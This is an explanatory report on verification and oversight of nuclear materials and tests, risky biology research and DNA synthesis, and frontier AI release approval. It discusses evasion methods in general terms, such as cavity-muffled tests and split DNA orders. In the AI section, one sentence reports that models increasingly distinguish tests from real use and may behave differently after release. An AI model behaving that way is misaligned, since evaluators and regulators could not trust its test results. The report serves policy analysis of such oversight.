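The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to make or acquire them. They may still run reactors, enrich uranium and train nuclear physicists, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

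Checks on nuclear weapons focus on material because the knowledge cannot be confined. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but a bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making these takes reactors and reprocessing plants or thousands of centrifuges. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, compare a ban on producing such material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The material is produced slowly in a few large plants that are hard to disguise, while turning it into weapons is quick, small-scale work that can pass for testing of ordinary explosives at any of many military bases.

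Safeguards work like an audit. The operator of a plant records all nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays there, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors weigh and sample some of it, put seals on containers and install cameras that run between visits. For each period they then calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

The result is almost never exactly zero, since some material sticks to pipes and all measurements have errors. The IAEA therefore compares the gap with the approximate amount from which somebody could make a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At a small research reactor, a gap of that size would stand out. But if a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure the flow only to within 1 percent, the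 uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. At plants of that size, inspectors rely heavily on cameras, seals and their knowledge of the building's layout.

Inspectors aim to detect a diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon, so they check separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month and low-enriched reactor fuel about once a year.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

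Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile Iraq was working to enrich uranium by several methods, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites. The inspectors had no practical way to look in these places. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to build a bomb before anyone could stop it. The Gulf War interrupted the work, and inspectors uncovered the wider programme in 1991.

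The audit had failed because it only tested whether a state's accounts were correct, and Iraq had left things out of them. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and certain research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, in some cases with two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces with cotton cloths. A laboratory can find single particles of uranium on a cloth and measure their enrichment, even if the equipment was removed long ago. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and the states of greatest concern have the most reason to refuse it.

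Even a clear warning may not stop a determined government. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused inspectors further access to two suspect sites, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had noticed in time, but other governments never found a response that worked.

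### Test bans

A ban on nuclear tests restricts a single step of development that is unusually hard to conceal. The first such treaty, in 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other states could detect them from a distance. It left underground tests legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory to investigate suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union, which regarded inspectors as spies, would accept no more than three.

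The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including those that a state describes as peaceful. It will not take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Its monitoring network is nevertheless largely complete, with about 300 stations and laboratories.

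Analysts distinguish an explosion from an earthquake by comparing the types of wave that its seismometers record. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in all directions and produces strong compression waves, which arrive first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce relatively more of the slower shear and surface waves. Analysts work out the location and depth of the source from the times at which the waves reach different stations. A source 30 kilometres down can't be a bomb, because nobody can drill a test shaft that deep. Other stations test the air for radioactive xenon, which can leak from an underground test and confirm that a blast was nuclear.

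For a test in hard rock, seismologists can estimate the magnitude *m* from the explosive yield *Y*, in thousands of tonnes of TNT:

*m* ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*.

A one-kiloton test therefore registers at about 4.5, which is easy to detect anywhere in the world. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was probably smaller, and the still-unfinished network detected it. A state might try to muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. In theory, this can weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so that one kiloton looks like 14 tonnes and registers at about 3.1. Monitors would have to distinguish that signal from over 100,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more each year, as well as many mine and quarry blasts. But the state would have to dig the cavity without anyone noticing, prevent gas from leaking and guess correctly how sensitive the nearest instruments are. Experiments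 with yields of a few tonnes or less could escape detection even without a cavity.

A test ban also leaves much weapons development unrestricted. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, and South Africa built six bombs without a test. States with long experience can maintain their weapons using computer simulations and data from earlier explosions. The ban mainly hinders states trying to move from a crude bomb to a hydrogen bomb, or to a warhead small enough for a missile, because they need tests to know whether the new design works.

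### Two theories of why inspection is so hard to agree

Political scientists have proposed two related explanations of why states accept intrusive checks in some of these cases and refuse them in others. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because an inspector who can see everything relevant to the treaty will also see things that would help in a war. This would explain why rivals fail to agree to limits that would save them both money, even though a state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting it look everywhere.

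In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other watches it. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the first state will keep a deal if

[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and *t* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the benefit of the deal that the cheat stands to lose, *G* is the value of having the weapon compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of the effort. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 60, *k* is 1 and *p* is 0.1. The deal then holds if the chance of detection is at least 45 percent. If the weapon becomes easier to build, so that *p* rises to 0.15 while the other values stay the same, the chance of detection must be at least 77 percent.

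That sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. Agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspection revealed nothing of military value, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

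Their starkest example is Iraq between 1991 and 2003. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had ended his weapons programmes, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. But he lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits mainly at these sites, and American officials took this as proof of hidden weapons. The United States invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

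The theory also explains some successes. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies and reporters could see the work. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused inspectors partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty used narrower checks, including a sensor at a factory exit that detected whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had concluded by then that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. According to the New Books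 Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has since argued in a book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make such agreements possible.

To find out which technologies make the problem worse, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 weapons technologies by two properties in *Dual Use Deception*. The first is how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armies and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see.

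| Military and civilian versions | Extent of use | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Long-range missiles from 1970 | Limits with few obstacles |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Intrusive inspection, or a ban on use alone |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | Warships, aircraft, tanks | Limits checked by spying or restricted visits |
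| Hard to tell apart | Wide | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology | Almost no agreements |

The two theories differ on why the superpowers failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the rockets had changed. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same pads, but later it put missiles in silos and used larger, different rockets for space launches. Both changes probably helped, which suggests that limits can be made easier to agree on either by improving monitoring or by making the dangerous version of a technology look different from the harmless one.

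### How well the theories fit

Nuclear safeguards fit both theories well. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors must go inside, but they learn little there about a country's tanks, aircraft or war plans. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets. They also thought inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb and give them less reason to attack.

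The nuclear test bans fit Coe and Vaynman's argument. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that each side could detect from its own territory and left out those that would have required on-site inspections. The 1996 treaty also banned peaceful nuclear explosions, which both superpowers had tried for digging and mining and which India had used to justify its 1974 test. This removed the ambiguity between civilian and weapons tests. Coe and Vaynman mention this type of solution in a footnote about military vehicles, where they note that if states ban the civilian version too, inspectors no longer have to tell the two apart, but everyone loses the civilian benefits.

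The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain. Modern biotechnology is difficult to distinguish from weapons work and is used throughout medicine, farming and industry, so Vaynman and Volpe would expect no treaty. They count the convention as support for their theory because it has no proper verification. This is partly fair, since the Soviet Union cheated on the scale they would predict. But the best explanation for why the treaty exists at all is probably that the United States had decided it did not need biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and neither theory covers this.

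Chemical weapons are a more serious difficulty for Vaynman and Volpe. They acknowledge that chemical and biological weapons both have a narrow military role and close relatives throughout the civilian economy. Yet they class chemical technology as narrow and modern biotechnology as wide, and only chemical weapons have a working inspectorate. Scale may explain more of this difference than their two properties do. A chemical arsenal consists of thousands of tonnes of material that inspectors can weigh, and making it requires industrial plants. A biological programme can begin with a vial of microbes, which will multiply in any suitable tank. The treaties with effective inspections all gave inspectors something bulky or scarce to measure.

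### What the theories predict for AI

Vaynman and Volpe are pessimistic about arms control for AI. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. They also expect armies and companies to use AI so widely that any government would fear what an inspector might learn. They recommend agreements on observable behaviour, but accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

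Coe and Vaynman do not discuss AI, but in their theory an agreement's success depends on what its inspections reveal. An agreement that required inspectors to read a rival's code or copy its weights would probably fail. One that limited the size of training runs might succeed if inspectors could measure the computing without learning what it was for, much as the sensor at the missile factory identified a banned type without exposing the others. Large data centres are at least as conspicuous as enrichment plants, but one building may hold both a company's most valuable models and an army's secret work. If the limit covered all large training runs, inspectors would not have to tell civilian runs from military ones, but companies could no longer train civilian models that needed runs above the limit.

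## Oversight of dangerous biological experiments

The Biological Weapons Convention allows work on microbes for peaceful purposes, so civilian laboratories need their own rules. Some stop an experiment before it produces anything, because microbes can escape by accident. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the disease killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. In 2004 researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS, a severe lung disease. The outbreak that followed infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother.

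Knowledge can also spread from a laboratory, and nobody can recall a method once it is published. In 2002 American scientists made infectious poliovirus from chemicals, using its published genetic sequence. Destroying every sample of the virus would therefore no longer rule out its return.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria with fairly simple equipment, so many laboratories could now do experiments like Berg's.

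In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but no scientist is known to have ignored it. The pause lasted about seven months, until some 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

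The scientists at Asilomar replaced the pause with containment matched to the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda.

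The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear. Institutions must follow the guidelines as a condition of NIH awards (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards, including unmodified pathogens.

Enforcement depended heavily on scientists' honesty. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the result and repeated the work with a permitted carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later, from a journalist. Companies that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that extended the rules to private laboratories in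 the city.

Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop work before anyone has been hurt. But the pause was short, few laboratories were ready to do the experiments, and everybody expected to resume. The experiments also turned out much safer than Berg's group had feared, so the lack of accidents is weak evidence that containment would have worked against a real danger.

### The H5N1 experiments

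By the end of 2011, health authorities knew of nearly 600 people who had caught the H5N1 bird flu virus, nearly all of them from birds. Almost 60 percent had died. Virologists disagreed about whether the virus could ever spread easily between people, and NIH funded two teams to investigate. Both used ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as humans do.

Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam introduced three mutations into the H5N1 bird flu virus, then passed it from one ferret to another ten times. After that, it could spread through the air to ferrets in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin put a mutated H5N1 surface protein on the flu virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic, and this hybrid also spread through the air. Neither virus killed the ferrets that caught it that way.

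The best time to control the experiments was before they were funded. NIH could have refused the money or asked for a safer design, such as using a weakened virus, but no American rule then required it to consider how others might misuse the results. Biosafety officials examined the work, but their job was to decide how the teams should contain the virus. By the summer of 2011 both viruses existed, and the remaining options were to guard the samples and limit who learned the method.

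Fouchier described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board could not order this. Its plan also required a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them, and none existed. American officials found that export controls and freedom of information law were both obstacles to creating one. Editors, reviewers and colleagues already had copies of the full papers.

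Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The advisory board reconsidered the papers in March, after they had been revised, and approved Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad. He applied under protest and received one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed publication by several months.

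In January 2012, flu researchers had also announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. The pause stopped new experiments of this type, but some had already been completed.

The two sides never agreed on the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used records of four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of work with dangerous pathogens, a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start a flu pandemic. Together, these give each laboratory a yearly chance of causing a pandemic of roughly 0.01 to 0.12 percent, or 1 to 11 percent for ten laboratories working for ten years.

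Fouchier replied that his own laboratory would do so less than once in 33 billion years. He lowered his estimate of the risk for each of the laboratory's safeguards, such as respirators, vaccination and isolation of exposed staff. Multiplying these reductions is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a worker does not notice an exposure, for example, neither isolation nor early treatment will help.

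The benefits are also hard to measure. Supporters said the work would tell health officials which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. H5N1 sampled from a Texas dairy worker in 2024 had one of Fouchier's five key mutations, but virologists had known since 2001 that this mutation helped the virus adapt to mammals.

### American rules since 2014

In 2014 a series of accidents at federal laboratories made the debate more urgent. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the White House stopped new funding for some of the riskiest experiments while it worked out a policy, and the rules have changed four times since then.

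| Date | Measure | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals | About 20 projects stopped; NIH later exempted about half |
| December 2017 | Review framework | Sent proposals likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen to a health department panel | Three projects reviewed in about five years |
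| May 2024 | Policy on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens | Combined earlier rules and covered more pathogens | Took effect in May 2025, a day after the president ordered a replacement |
| May 2025 | Executive order 14292 | Ended funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in some countries and suspended the rest | 40 projects suspended |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Banned federal funding for seven kinds of result | Suspensions still in place in late November 2026 |

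The panel reviewed so few projects under the 2017 framework partly because NIH staff decided which ones to refer, and because the framework exempted vaccine development and disease surveillance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found in 2023 that the framework did not explain when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated". Officials could therefore have missed projects that the panel should have reviewed, though the framework's defenders could reply that few scientists do such work.

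The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) goes much further than a review. It bans federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, if serious harm to society could follow:

- making a microbe or toxin more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
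- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated one

Scientists must judge their own proposals and sign a statement of the result. If a project could produce one of the seven, their institution assesses it and an independent federal board reviews it, normally within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project carries no such risk. Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

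Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy. In late November, NIH's requirements were still pending and the projects it had identified were still paused, according to *Immediate*, a Harvard Medical School list of rule changes for its researchers.

### Defining an experiment by its result

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier American rules relied heavily on lists of pathogens, while the 2026 policy is based on what an experiment might lead to. A list is easy to apply but misses anything new, as the chemical schedules missed Novichok agents. A test based on results avoids this problem, but it requires scientists to predict the outcomes of experiments that they often run to find out what will happen.

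An experiment can be hard to classify even when its result is known. In 2022 scientists at Boston University gave the original Covid virus the spike protein of Omicron, a milder variant. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice they infected, while the original virus killed all of them and Omicron killed none. A reviewer's verdict would therefore depend on whether they compared the hybrid with Omicron or with the original. The university said that it had no duty to clear the experiment with NIH, because it had paid for the work itself.

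Another problem is that experiments can have unexpected results. An NIH grant supported experiments in Wuhan, China, in which a hybrid bat coronavirus made mice sicker than the original virus did. (The viruses were too distantly related to the Covid virus to have caused the pandemic.) NIH had decided beforehand that its review rules did not apply, because nobody had shown that these viruses could infect people. It told Congress in 2021 that the result was unexpected. Under the 2026 policy, scientists who get such a result must stop immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours, but by then the new virus is already in the laboratory.

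Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy's wording could make it either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the policy an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. Both gave their views in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report republished by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

The list of suspended projects is the clearest evidence of lost research. About half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some studied antibodies. A tuberculosis researcher who grows resistant bacteria to learn how a drug fails could fall under the third banned result, although resistant strains already arise in patients. Until NIH granted exemptions, the 2014 pause similarly stopped scientists from adapting the MERS virus to mice, which they needed to do to test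 treatments.

The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. The government replies in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that it has replaced several complicated and subjective policies with one clear standard, and that the ban does not cover essential medicines or defences against bioterrorism. The policy also allows a faster review, within 30 days, for work needed in an emergency or for national security. The rules have led to suspensions of work well outside the H5N1 type of experiment, but no one can yet say which discoveries those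 suspensions have delayed.

### Research without federal money

The American funding rules have the same gap as the 1976 guidelines. A company or foundation that pays for its own work can lawfully run experiments in its laboratory that a federally funded university may not. The 2026 policy narrows the gap by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences money to report dangerous work even when someone else paid for it. The government only "strongly encouraged" equivalent oversight at institutions that receive no such money, and warned that ignoring this could affect future funding. It acknowledged that a full ban would need legislation.

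Withdrawing money is nevertheless a quick way to stop research. NIH suspended 40 projects without needing a new law, and most academic scientists depend on its funding. But the rule is least effective against people who have private money and a reason to hide their work.

### Licences to hold pathogens

Licensing requirements apply regardless of who funds the work. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Congress responded by regulating transfers of dangerous pathogens. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress also required laboratories to register before possessing such pathogens.

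The resulting Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen microbes and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must accept inspections, keep inventories and report losses or releases. The FBI runs background checks on the people who will have access. Some experiments need separate approval, including those that make a listed pathogen resistant to a drug doctors use against it. The 2026 funding policy left these rules in force.

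A licence cannot guarantee that a laboratory or its staff will behave safely. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist whose job gave him access to the bacteria. In 2015 the army discovered that one of its registered laboratories, at Dugway in Utah, had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, believing that it had killed the bacteria with radiation. Nearly 200 laboratories had received samples. A company in Maryland exposed the error when it grew bacteria from one of them.

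Licensing also covers only listed pathogens, so it may not cover a newly made one. Officials added certain hybrids of the SARS and Covid viruses to the list in 2021, but only after recognising the danger. Requiring a licence for a microbe does not stop anyone from ordering its genetic material and building it.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. Many compare each order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms, and staff review the matches and check who the customer is. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the first screening efforts to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Screening began as a voluntary practice, and companies that skipped it could charge less than those that paid for the software and staff to do it carefully.

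Two tests show how screening can fail. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The test did not measure whether an amateur could have built the virus. In a study published in 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, changing their sequences in ways that might preserve their function. Existing screening software missed many of the variants, and after an update it still missed about 3 percent of those most likely to function. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous.

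Since 2025, federally funded researchers have had to buy DNA from suppliers that say they screen orders. A stricter policy followed on November 5, 2026. It will require these suppliers to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. They must also verify customers and keep records for at least eight years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NIST will test suppliers with disguised orders, so the government no longer has to rely on their claims.

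The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. NIH will require its grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers from July 13, 2027, and its rule for the machines will start on October 11, 2027.

Esvelt told *Science* that the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but he worried that an attacker could still split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. Gronvall pointed out that machines already in laboratories are exempt, and that scientists can modify a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Both experts' comments appear in Chinese in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, and its funding is uncertain.

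The new rules, like the earlier ones, apply only where federal money is involved, so a supplier that sells only to private customers has no duty to screen. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to such sales, and many suppliers support this because it would stop careless competitors from undercutting them. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter requesting a law. A domestic law would still not cover foreign suppliers' sales to foreign customers, although Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) argues that many of these suppliers would adopt American standards to keep access to the American market.

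One biosecurity funder wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the field met both targets, a determined buyer might find one of the remaining suppliers, so the funder also wants companies and governments to avoid revealing which suppliers are weakest.

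### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks and natural DNA uses right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes with molecules that fit the microbes' shapes, so a mirror bacterium might evade these defences in people, animals and plants. The viruses and single-celled predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could use fewer nutrients than ordinary bacteria can, but some simple nutrients have no handedness, and others occur in both forms. The scientists concluded that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in many species and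 might be impossible to remove from the environment. They did not think laboratory containment was enough.

Some of the signatories had themselves been working towards mirror cells. They estimated that making one was at least a decade away and would need a large investment. Restricting the work at this stage therefore has an advantage that was missing in the H5N1 debate. A laboratory that ignored the restriction would have to solve many difficult problems first, so others would have years to notice and respond. Few people would lose their current work. If the restriction came only after someone had made the organism, the only safeguard left would be to keep the stored samples secure.

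The proposal would not restrict mirror molecules, because the body breaks them down slowly and some may make good drugs. It is harder to decide where research should stop between making these molecules and making a living cell. A mirror ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins, could make such drugs much more cheaply but would also remove one of the main obstacles to creating a mirror bacterium. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory has built parts of this machinery, argues that a living mirror cell is too remote to justify halting research on the molecules.

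The US policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms under its first banned result, so American agencies may not fund it. The policy does not forbid private work or purely computational design, and it does not apply to foreign laboratories that use no American money.

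## Approval before an AI model is released

NIH could suspend 40 biology projects without a new law because it was paying for them. Private companies pay for frontier AI models, so a government that wants to stop one usually needs legal authority. Pre-release approval would give the government that authority at a single point, by requiring a company to get permission before offering a model to anyone else. Most of the rules that governments have adopted or proposed use parts of this design but don't require permission.

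### The steps of an approval

An approval rule must specify which models it covers, since no regulator could examine every small model published. Thresholds based on training compute are convenient because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But a model's danger also depends on its data and design, which these thresholds don't measure. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, recommends using compute as a first filter and capability tests as a complement. Capability tests track danger more closely, but nobody can run them until the model exists. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as companies instead of singling out particular models or uses.

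Once a model is covered, its developer submits a description of the model, the results of the company's own tests and a plan for safeguards. Examiners also need to use the model, ideally in two versions: the one meant for customers, to test how well the safeguards work, and one that never refuses requests, to test what the model could do for someone who steals it or strips the safeguards from published weights.

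Choosing an examiner involves a trade-off between knowledge and independence. The company's staff know the model best but want to release it. Government scientists can use classified information about weapons, but there are few of them. Private evaluators can expand to meet demand but usually depend on fees from the companies they evaluate.

The hardest step is setting a standard. A single test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that it can't, because a better prompt or an extra tool might succeed next month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so after release. Even with perfect measurements, regulators would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

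A regulator can either approve each release or have a fixed period in which to object. If it is short of staff, requiring approval delays every model, while a fixed period lets dangerous models through when it ends before the regulator has reviewed them.

The model will also change after approval. Developers update models often, connect them to new tools, let customers fine-tune them and sometimes publish their weights. Companies might put off security fixes if every change needed approval, but if no changes did, the model in use would soon differ from the one that was approved.

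### What drug regulators control before approval

In spring 2026, American officials considered compulsory licensing modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). The FDA approves a drug if there is substantial evidence that it works and the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. But by the time a company applies for approval, the agency has usually been overseeing the drug for years.

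Congress extended that oversight after the thalidomide disaster. In 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, held up the application because she thought the safety data were inadequate. But federal law hardly regulated trials at the time, and the company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use. Nearly 20,000 patients took them. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the FDA later identified 17 affected babies in the United States, including some whose mothers had got the drug abroad.

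Since reforms in 1962, a company has had to submit its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial before it gives a new drug to people. It must then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial. The first trials usually involve a few dozen people, and later ones involve hundreds or thousands. After approval, the company needs further permission for major changes to how it makes the drug.

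A rule that covered only the release of AI models would resemble US drug law before 1962, which required approval to sell a new drug but not to test it on people. The nearest equivalent of a drug trial is letting a model act on real computers for the developer's staff or selected customers, and the rule would not restrict this.

The comparison also breaks down in two places. A rejected drug does nothing in a warehouse, but a company can go on using a rejected model, and a thief can copy it. And the FDA judges a drug for particular patients at particular doses, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use against which to weigh its risks. (Doctors may prescribe a drug for other purposes, but they are trained and licensed, unlike most users of a chatbot.)

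### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act ties most duties on model developers to "placing on the market", which means first offering a model in the EU, whether paid or free. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, except for tests of AI systems in real-world conditions. It also exempts models made solely for scientific research. The Act does not require official approval for general-purpose models.

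Developers must prepare technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

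A developer may have to notify the Commission well before release, because notice is due within two weeks of meeting the 10^25-operation threshold or learning that the model will meet it. A cluster that takes 29 days to reach 10^26 operations would reach 10^25 in about three days. According to the law's preamble, companies should know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, because they plan training runs in advance. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, so developers should assess systemic risk during training. A company with no plans to offer the model in Europe would probably have no obligations to the Commission.

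The guidelines also apply a compute test to modified models. Anyone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This exempts small businesses that adapt a model to their own needs. It also does not cover the most worrying modification, removing a model's refusals, which takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

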